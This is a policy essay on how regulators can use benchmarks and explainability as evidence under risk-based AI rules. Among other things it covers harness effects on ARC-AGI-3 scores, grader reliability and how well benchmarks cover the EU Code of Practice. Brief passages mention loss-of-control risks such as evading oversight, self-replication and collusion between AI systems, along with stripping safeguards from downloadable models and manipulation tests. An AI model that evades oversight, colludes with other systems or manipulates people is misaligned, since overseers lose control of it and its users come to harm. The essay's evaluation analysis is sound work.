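# Evaluation benchmarks and explainability as evidence for risk-based AI regulation

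## Risk-based AI regulation and why lawmakers asked for benchmarks and explanations

Under risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), legal duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could cause. The maker of an app that touches up holiday photos has few or no legal duties, while the maker of software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend may have to test it, document it, enter it in a public register and ensure that a person makes the final decision. The European Union (EU) based its AI Act, adopted in 2024, on this principle.

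Risk-based regulation needs evidence about individual systems, which is hard to get for AI. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives three reasons: the historical record is short, models change quickly, and models do not always behave after release as they did in controlled tests. To fill this gap, lawmakers and their advisers in the United States and Europe have since 2023 asked for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do, and for systems whose outputs people can explain.

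### Tiers by use and tiers by capability

A risk-based scheme sorts systems into tiers, each with its own duties. Lawmakers can sort by what people use a system for or by how capable it is.

Sorting by use is the older method. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each medical device into one of three classes by judging the risk of the use its manufacturer declares. Each higher class adds duties to those of the classes below it. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues use the FDA's system as a template for AI regulation. They note that EU legislators instead listed risky uses in the law in advance, whereas the FDA starts from the manufacturer's declaration.

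The EU list has four tiers. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. The second tier, high-risk systems, covers AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product. Providers of these systems carry most of the duties. The main duty for chatbots and AI-generated images is to tell people that AI is involved. All other systems, including spam filters and most video games, carry almost no new duties. The list gives firms some certainty, since a company that sells CV-screening software can look up its tier before building the product. It also puts careful and careless hiring tools in the same tier.

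A list of uses works well for software with one job but poorly for a general-purpose model, because the same model can summarise a novel, rank job applicants or help someone write malicious code, and its developer may not know which of these a customer has in mind. EU legislators therefore added a separate category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk. It covers the most capable general models, whatever their use, and gives their developers extra testing and reporting duties.

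Capability is difficult to measure directly, so some proposals use a proxy, usually the amount of computation used to train the model. A developer can calculate this before release, but it only roughly indicates what the finished model can do.

Under either method a regulator has to settle three questions of fact:

- Which tier does the system belong in?
- Do its safeguards work?
- Can the people it affects understand its output well enough to contest it?

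When a system's risk tier depends on its use, the maker declares that use, but makers can misdescribe their products and customers can use approved software for other purposes. Buckley and colleagues propose that a regulator examine registered systems, reclassify any that their makers misreported, and record each deployment separately, down to the individual shop. When the tier depends on capability, a declaration does little to establish it, so someone has to test the system.

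The question of safeguards arises after systems are sorted by risk. A vendor may have corrected a hiring tool for bias against women, and a developer may have trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The law presumes that these measures work on real applicants and real requests. The question of contesting an output concerns the person it affects. A rejected applicant has little to argue with if she never learns what counted against her.

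*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, states that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." The article compares two checklists for public bodies that buy AI, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, with what experts can verify today. Experts already have many usable measures of data and model quality, but far fewer ways to link those measures to real outcomes or to certify the situations in which a system will work well.

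### Evaluation, benchmark, explainability, interpretability

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found no consensus on what "evaluation" covers and described it as a contested term, like "audit".

Broadly, an evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it. Experts who spend a week trying to make a chatbot misbehave are running an evaluation, and so is a hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool on one ward. A benchmark is a narrower type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so testers can compare how well different systems do the same tasks. A regulator will use some kind of evaluation to decide whether a system belongs in a higher risk tier or whether a safeguard works.

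Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output. *Directions of Technical Innovation* distinguishes between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why a bank refused a loan, and may include what the applicant could change to get a different answer. A global explanation describes the whole model, so that an inspector can look for faults before it goes into service. Local explanations are the most directly relevant to the right to contest a decision.

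Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works. People can easily read a short decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, but they cannot read a large neural network that way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal computations of these networks do. They mainly want to explain why a model behaves as it does, in the hope of predicting its behaviour in situations that no one has tested.

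Official texts often blur these distinctions. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they often rely on "coarse notions" of explanation. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recommends that rules requiring explanations name their audience, because an engineer who wants to improve a model, a customer who wants a rough idea of how it works and an oversight body that wants to hold the model's owner to account need different things. It also warns against treating explainability as a goal in itself, since an explanation can make people wrongly believe they understand a complex system.

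### The requests from 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers asked for explanations before the current debate over AI regulation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, requires lenders to tell applicants why they refused credit, and it still shapes how lenders use explanation software. The preamble to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an automated system, but that passage is not legally binding. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government, in force since 2019, requires a "meaningful explanation" and requires a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases.

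In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2023) invited public comment on AI accountability. The agency, part of the Commerce Department, was looking for measures that could give outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems are legal, effective and safe. Three computer scientists, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, Nicholas Perello and Yair Zick, replied with a white paper, which they summarised in UMass Amherst's *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Buckley and colleagues, a group that includes all three, have since developed the proposal.

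Grabowicz and colleagues wanted requirements for testing and explanation to rise with risk. In the fuller version of their proposal, the regulator leaves minimal-risk systems alone. Makers of limited-risk systems register them and state their intended use. A high-risk system also gets an "AI card", a standard public record of its test results and the factors that drive its decisions, so that anyone can compare it with competing systems. The regulator rarely orders full outside audits, doing so only when it has evidence of wrongdoing, or at random for high-risk models in very wide use.

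The case for new benchmarks began with doubts about existing ones. After OpenAI published impressive exam results for its GPT-4 model, critics argued that some test questions had probably been in the model's training data, which would inflate the scores. Grabowicz and colleagues proposed separating a system's developers from its testers. They took the idea from SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which developers know the goals and structure of a test but never see its content. They also wanted benchmarks that are specific to each high-risk use and reflect the messy conditions of real deployment.

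Their case for explanations came from discrimination law. Under US employment law, a worker who challenges a hiring practice may have to show that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, and workers seldom know what alternatives exist. The proposal uses input influence measures, which estimate how much each piece of information about a person changes the system's output. If one bank's model relies on applicants' zip codes much more than other banks' models do, zip code may be standing in for race, and a regulator would have grounds to investigate. The researchers acknowledge that a dishonest developer can manipulate these explanation methods and that the methods can work less well for some protected groups than for others. They ask audit designers to account for both problems.

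Grabowicz and colleagues called their approach "lightweight", despite its many parts. They opposed mandatory licences for AI development, which they thought would mainly keep out small firms, and they expected published comparisons to push AI makers to compete on safety, as car makers do. The weak point of the plan is that this competition depends on buyers consulting the register. The researchers say the register's reputation will probably decide whether the policy succeeds.

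In the US, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, two Democrats and two Republicans, held nine forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023 and published a roadmap for Senate committees in May 2024. The senators had heard proposals to classify AI systems by the amount of computation, by the number of parameters (the values set during training) and by use. They favoured a regime that "focuses on the capabilities of AI systems" and changes as the research does. This made testing central, and they asked committees to support standard methods for risk testing and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. They suggested proxy measures for capabilities that tests cannot yet measure directly.

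The working group considered explanations use by use, and its concern was enforcing existing law. If a company cannot say how its "black box" reaches decisions, regulators cannot easily tell whether the company obeys civil rights or consumer protection law. Where the law demands a clear understanding of an automated system, the senators wrote, opacity "may be unacceptable". They encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary" for high-impact uses, but did not propose a general duty to explain. The roadmap was advisory and left each decision to a committee.

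The EU AI Act is binding law, and its stated aim is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Legislators set this duty before agreed methods for measuring accuracy existed, so the same article requires the European Commission to work with measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, such as a bank or employer, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right, in certain cases, to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them.

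In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose first pillar opens with the removal of "red tape". The plan also contains one of the fullest official requests for evidence about AI. It acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration's reason for funding a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. A separate passage on building "an AI evaluations ecosystem" tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to test AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. It also calls for secure sites where researchers can test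 systems in real-world settings, including farming, transport and health care.

The most recent request appeared on the policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in a guest article that does not state the OECD's official position. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in practice, either because scores are too high or because the test setting differs from the real one. Tiedrich, a professor and consultant, expects better evaluation to bring trust, security, wider use, better returns on investment and quicker policy decisions. The OECD says its own AI capability indicators are meant to let governments verify for themselves what technology leaders and researchers claim about AI progress.

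### Four motives

Four different purposes lie behind these requests, and they do not all call for the same evidence.

The work of Grabowicz and colleagues, the Senate group's chapter on high-impact uses and Article 86 all focus mainly on protecting individual rights. The harm they address is a wrong or discriminatory decision about one person. The useful evidence is a comparison of outcomes between groups, plus reasons the person can act on.

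The public safety motive is to prevent harm to many people at once, including people who have never used the system. It led the Senate group to urge detailed testing and to ask companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, and it underlies the EU's category of systemic risk. Testers concerned with public safety want to know the worst a model can do, and an average score gives little information about that.

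National security depends partly on whether a country can rely on its own AI systems, which is why the Action Plan addresses interpretability. It also depends on what adversaries could do with a model. The Senate working group asked committees for a way to tell when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy restricts nuclear weapons data. Such a rule would need a reliable measure of capability.

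The fourth motive is to speed up adoption. According to the Action Plan, slow uptake in large organisations holds AI back more than any lack of models or tools, and one cause is distrust, notably in health care. The plan therefore calls for national standards for particular industries and measurements of how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". A hospital manager reading such results wants to know how the product performs in ordinary use.

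Explainability research done for one purpose may not serve another. If DARPA's researchers learn to interpret the internals of a large neural network, a person refused a loan will still need a short reason in plain words. Lenders can already give such reasons for simple scoring models, but those reasons don't help a general predict how a targeting system will behave in unfamiliar terrain. A legislature that funds "explainability" without naming the purpose may not get the kind it wanted.

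Even so, people who want light regulation and people who want strict regulation ask for much of the same research. The Trump administration, which set out to cut AI rules, wants a science of evaluation, and so do the EU legislators who wrote the most detailed rules. In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the money for interpretability and saw a "bipartisan consensus emerging on AI policy" in many of the plan's provisions. The staff of the House Science Committee (2026) noted that the plan and an earlier House report, from a group that California Democrat Ted Lieu helped to lead, both favoured work on AI evaluations.

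The agreement is easy to reach because funding research imposes no duty on any company. It also serves different aims. The Action Plan calls for regulators to explore using evaluations to apply existing law to AI, which would weaken the case for new law. Supporters of the AI Act need the same tests to enforce it. Tiedrich says that even mature evaluations could be voluntary in one country and compulsory in another.

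The two camps disagree about what governments should do before the research produces results. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that governments need not wait to make decisions, since firms and public services are already using AI. According to the OECD, the share of firms using it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

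## What a benchmark score says about a risk named in law

Benchmark scores are the evidence that regulators can get most easily today. Developers publish them with each new model, and outsiders with access can run the same tests on competing models. But people must first choose which tasks to include, what software to put around the model, how to mark the answers and how to combine the marks. Each choice can change the score, and each affects whether the score is relevant to a risk named in law.

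### How testers build and run a benchmark

AILuminate, for example, is a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, describes a test of general-purpose chatbots that covers only hazards arising from text. These hazards fall into 12 categories in three groups. Physical hazards could lead directly to bodily harm, nonphysical hazards could cause psychological, social or economic damage, and contextual hazards depend on the situation.

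The benchmark consists of prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies. Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that some of the prompts are public and others are kept private to prevent gaming. Developers cannot train a model on the private prompts, though they can practise on the public ones.

The tester then sends each prompt to the chatbot and records the reply. Testing an AI agent, a model that takes many actions on its own, requires additional software called a harness, which gives the model its tools, passes its actions to the test environment and controls how much memory it has.

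When a benchmark has an answer key, a program can mark it by comparing the model's choice of A, B, C or D with the correct letter. Agent tests often use a fixed rule too, such as checking a database for the right booking. A reply to someone who talks about self-harm has no single correct wording, so a person or another model has to judge it. Testers often choose a model because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies quickly or cheaply.

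Finally, the tester combines the marks, which loses information. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous replies to 60% of the prompts in one of 12 categories and to none in the other 11. If every category counts equally, its overall failure rate is 5%, the same as that of a chatbot that fails 5% of the prompts in every category. If the first chatbot's failures are all in the weapons category, a regulator would want to treat the two very differently, but needs the separate category scores to do so.

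Vanschoren reports that many models fail AILuminate more than 10% of the time. This is a useful warning, but the designers chose the prompts to cause trouble, so the failure rate does not show how often real conversations go wrong. The test also measures what a model tends to do (its propensity), not what it is able to do. A model that refuses every question about weapons may still have the knowledge, and someone who removes its safeguards could gain access to it.

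### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that has little to do with safety, provides the clearest record of how a harness can affect a score. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline.

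ARC Prize tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses features built by the model's developer to keep the model's private reasoning between requests and summarise long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports GPT-6 Astra's results on both. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports ARC Prize's November 2026 figures for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

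| OpenAI model | Period (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Settings other than the harness also affect the score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

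OpenAI had explained the reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the effect was large.

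A harness can change how models rank as well as their scores. In July, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. OpenAI claimed that its model beat Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's own settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, treating the models identically would not have been neutral.

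Both harnesses are legitimate. The standard one is better for comparing developers under equal conditions, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous should care more about the stronger setup, because ordinary customers get those settings and a malicious user would look for them. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. With too little elicitation, a dangerous model will look weak.

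A score is easy to misread when it is reported without its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize's list of results shows GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, less than two months apart. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement in the model, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the software around it.

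### How far graders agree

Graders make errors too, and researchers often don't measure them. Simple agreement rates are a poor guide to these errors. If 95 of 100 agent runs are safe, a grader that marks every run "safe" will agree with a careful human 95% of the time but miss all five unsafe runs. Statisticians therefore use coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

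In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on agent evaluation from 2022 to 2026 and found that 26 reported no coefficient of this kind. Caban checked this reading by having three language models from different companies code the papers independently. Caban and the models agreed well on which coefficient, if any, each paper reported, with an alpha of 0.834.

Caban's broader claim has weaker support. By Caban's coding, 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure of agreement, reported one incompletely or had none. The four coders reached an alpha of only 0.549 on that judgment, and their estimates ranged from about 61% to 84%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the model coders gave as evidence were not in the papers. Caban also picked papers to cover known types of failure, and five of the 55 did no rating, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field.

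Direct measurements of graders are more worrying. Caban cites a study by Gurram that compared automated graders with two human annotators. A grader that searched for matching text agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.049, barely better than chance. A panel of three language models reached 0.432 and a single small model reached 0.567, so adding judges did not help. The two humans agreed with each other at 0.835. Caban proposes a minimum kappa of 0.80 when a score decides deployment or compliance, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.67 for exploratory work. None of the automated graders in Gurram's study reached 0.67.

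The tasks can be faulty even before grading. A review of ten popular agent benchmarks, also cited by Caban, found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Some tests use a language model to simulate the customer, and agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model was used.

Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through bad tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated customers and 25% through bad grading, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it should be used only as one, because it assumes that the errors are independent and multiplies three different kinds of quantity: a distance between sets of tasks, a correlation and an agreement coefficient. It is still a fair illustration of how a pipeline can lose much of its validity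 even when each stage looks tolerable on its own.

### Leaked questions and saturated tests

Benchmarks become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, as critics suspected in the case of GPT-4's exam results. Tests also become saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores barely differ.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both problems into one small model. They write a system's published score, *s*, as

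*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε* / *B*

Here *q* is the system's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias such as the boost from leaked questions, *ε* is random error and *B* is the benchmark's power to separate systems. As *B* falls, the random error counts for more. They calculate *B* by adding up the contribution of each question *j*:

*B* = Σ *ω*ⱼ · *φ*(*θ*ⱼ − *c*) · (1 − *z*ⱼ)

In this sum, *ω* is the question's weight, *θ* is its difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z* is the question's exposure, from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. The function *φ* is highest when a question's difficulty matches the best models' ability. Questions that are far too easy or that no model can answer add almost nothing. A fully exposed question adds nothing, however hard it is.

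Esposito and Zhang did not fit this model to benchmark scores, but the history of ARC-AGI-3 follows it closely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, near the bottom of the scale. By November, six entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 96% and 100%, too close together for the games to separate them meaningfully. Five smaller or openly available models tested in October and November scored between 0.17% and 5.81%, so a saturated test can still show a regulator which models are far behind the frontier.

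OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A perfect score on a test of dangerous abilities is a clear warning, but because the test is saturated, a regulator cannot use it to judge how much further the model's ability goes or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Replacing outdated questions is expensive because only leading experts can write problems that the best models fail, and the cost rises as models improve. Vanschoren recommends that authorities revise capability benchmarks every six months and thinks the same schedule should probably apply to safety benchmarks. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 99% about six months after its launch.

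As a remedy, Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret but publishing how experts write them, how graders mark them and when new ones replace old ones. ARC Prize already does part of this by reporting top scores only on question sets that it does not release to the public (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Keeping benchmark questions secret helps only if whoever holds them is trustworthy. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. The two organisations kept the partnership secret until OpenAI had released its o3 model, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise, and its models have since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which leaked answers cannot explain.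 Meta is a plainer example of manipulation. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

### Does the test measure the risk?

A benchmark's questions can be secret, new and accurately marked, and the benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It matters most for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or the danger that a model will manipulate people.

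Branford and Kraft use a framework by Wallach and colleagues that splits measurement into stages. Testers start with a loose concept that people understand differently, define it precisely for one purpose, build a test from that definition and use the test to produce scores. For "harmful manipulation", one of the risks named in EU rules, a tester might settle on "persuading someone over a long conversation to act against their own interests" and then build simulated conversations to match. If the tester skips the definition and uses whatever questions about lying are at hand, the scores will be precise but nobody will know what they mean.

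Measurement researchers check the result in several ways. They ask whether the tasks cover the whole concept, whether scores predict something that matters outside the test, and whether scores correlate with other tests of the same quality but not with tests of different qualities. Safety benchmarks can fail the last check. Earlier research found that high scores on them often reflect a model's general capability and size. A developer could therefore report better "safety" after training a larger model, a practice critics call safetywashing.

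Benchmark designers rarely document any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. According to Branford and Kraft's summary of the results, more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and slightly less than half were published without any argument or evidence that the test measured its target.

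Although the review shows poor documentation, a benchmark with no stated definition may still work well. But a regulator who has to defend a decision in court needs a written justification, which many published benchmarks lack. Bean and colleagues therefore released a checklist for designers.

### Testing the tests against the EU Code of Practice

For a regulator, construct validity raises the question of whether existing benchmarks cover the risks that the law names. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's duties into concrete commitments for the developers of the most capable models. It names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over autonomous models. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to these risks.

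Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared this list with the benchmarks that developers use. They went through the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and noted which tests appeared. They then chose six for close study, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics:

- MMLU, 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, 58,492 questions on social bias
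- CommonsenseQA, 10,962 questions on everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard, 6,511 questions on tasks that earlier models found difficult
- Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions by academic experts, which no company report mentioned but which the researchers added as a newer comparison
- TruthfulQA, 790 questions that invite common falsehoods

Together these contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each one by which of the 22 capabilities and propensities it tested. One question could count towards several.

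Three propensities dominated. The sorter linked 104,640 questions to hallucination (presenting false information as fact), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. When the researchers averaged the shares across the six benchmarks, so that MMLU's size would not skew the result, hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant questions and unreliability for 31.2%.

Few questions covered dangerous capabilities. Offensive cyber skills had 31, CBRN weapons 17 and autonomy five. No questions covered three capabilities that are central to the scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them, also had no questions.

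Even the risks with many questions are measured less well than the counts suggest. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the hallucination questions, but these are ordinary exam questions in which a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Most of the 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent" test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, and knowing these theories does not show that the model will respect its user's wishes.

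The paper's totals for each risk have the same problem. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, and they conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. But only 642 questions, well under 1%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The rest of the total comes mainly from questions about hallucination and bias, and a model can make mistakes or repeat stereotypes without being good at manipulating people. On this evidence, manipulation is nearly as neglected as the other three risks.

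### How reliable the sorting was

To check the sorter, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three language models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The capabilities figure is respectable for a research survey but falls below Caban's proposed minimum for compliance decisions.

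The overall agreement is weak evidence of agreement on the rare categories, which matter most. Only 17 of almost 195,000 questions carried the CBRN label, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none. The agreement figures therefore come almost entirely from common categories such as hallucination and bias.

One result looks like a sorting error. According to the paper, Humanity's Last Exam is almost the only benchmark that tests a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and 1,852 of its questions do so. The sorter also linked 1,852 of its questions to hallucination and 1,855 to unreliability. It probably gave all three labels to the same academic questions, most of which have nothing to do with harmful use. These questions make up more than half of the paper's total for CBRN risk.

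The finding of zero coverage holds despite these doubts. Prandi and colleagues argue that even a sizeable error rate would not change it, and the nature of the tests supports them, because a multiple-choice exam in law or chemistry cannot show whether a model would hide its actions from its overseers.

The choice of six benchmarks is a bigger limitation. The researchers' survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the six do not include it. The researchers also left out confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo because they did not consider these part of standard public accountability. That is reasonable for judging what the public can check, but a regulator may be able to see the confidential results, so it probably faces a smaller gap than one would infer from the 17 questions on weapons.

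### What newer benchmarks add

Vanschoren lists tests designed to assess the Code's four risks directly. Comparing these tests with the counts from Prandi and colleagues shows where specialists have begun to fill the gaps.

| Risk in the Code | Questions on the central capability in the six older benchmarks | Examples of newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31 | Meta's CyberSecEval |
| CBRN weapons | 17 | AILuminate's CBRN prompts; RAND's work on models' biological knowledge |
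| Harmful manipulation | 642 | OpenAI's MakeMePay; OpenDeception |
| Loss of control | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | METR's time horizon |

Cybersecurity is the most mature area, with tests for hacking skills, misuse of tools that run code, and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The other rows need more careful interpretation. AILuminate tests whether a chatbot answers a dangerous request, so a model that knows a great deal about weapons could still score well if it is trained to refuse. In MakeMePay, one AI tries to talk another into handing over money, which may be easier or harder than persuading a person.

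METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is good evidence of growing autonomy, which an agent would need to escape control. But a model could work alone for days and follow its instructions throughout, so the time horizon doesn't test whether it would evade oversight. Vanschoren describes the evaluation of both manipulation and loss of control as still in its early stages.

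Safety benchmarks fall short more in quality and coverage than in number. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 open safety datasets. Many are very narrow, and many were written by language models, which can make them unreliable. Traditional safety tests also focus on harmful content such as biased or toxic text, while the Code puts more weight on security and misuse.

### Benchmarks as a first screen

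A tester can run the same benchmark on fifty models, repeat the run next month and compare the results, while a team of human experts would need weeks for each model and might look for different problems each time. Benchmarks are also cheap enough for small developers and university researchers to use, so outsiders can check a company's results. The critics here want to improve benchmarks rather than abolish them. Caban wants more reliable reporting, and Esposito and Zhang want public investment in better questions.

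Vanschoren proposes using benchmarks in stages. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of capability tests, with some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a set level, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive tests for particular risks. This would spare small developers most of the cost. Vanschoren also suggests using safety scores to help classify models under the AI Act.

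Screening is better at finding a risk than at ruling one out. If a chatbot gives usable instructions for a poison in response to one prompt in a public test, the regulator has found a problem, whatever the quality of the other prompts. A clean result proves much less, because the test may not include the dangerous prompt, its questions may have been in the model's training data, or the grader may have overlooked a bad reply.

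An initial benchmark screen can also miss a capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 after it had, according to OpenAI, solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. A screen that relied on that score would have classed it as weak. Regulators can reduce this danger by testing models with the settings customers get, running several different benchmarks and setting a low score threshold for closer testing. Prandi and colleagues want regulators to combine scores with other evidence, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring of models in use.

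## Whether a test result holds in real use

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, often over a few minutes. The harms named in laws happen to people, who use the model through a product, possibly for months. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test conditions, and a regulator who acts on a score assumes the score has some.

### Validity inside and outside the test

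Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) say in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI) should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability if governments are to rely on them. Portability means that different organisations can easily run the same test.

A result has internal validity if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. Many AI evaluations lack it. Rewording the questions can change a model's score substantially. Even with fixed wording, one experiment got noisy results over ten runs of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A test with too few questions or runs can miss a real ability or exaggerate a small one. Paskov and colleagues recommend specifying sample sizes and statistical tests, randomising the order of questions and showing that the questions did not appear in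 the training data.

A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which Meta lets people download. Meta tested how often the model complied with requests for harmful content, but anyone with a copy can cheaply train the safeguards away. Meta's figure may be accurate for the model as released, but it gives little idea of what a malicious user could get from a modified copy.

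Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This requires testers to record details such as hardware and software versions and share their materials securely. A reproducible result can still lack external validity. For example, even if many laboratories repeated Meta's test and got the same result, they would not learn what Llama 3 does without its safeguards.

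In RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), Paskov and colleagues compiled practices for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation. They drew on fields with a long history of experiments, including psychology, economics and biology.

### What separates a test from use

Testers usually write clear and complete questions, but ordinary people often don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks in technical language, but readers often treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices. A novice may not know which details matter, and may not recognise the right answer when the model gives it.

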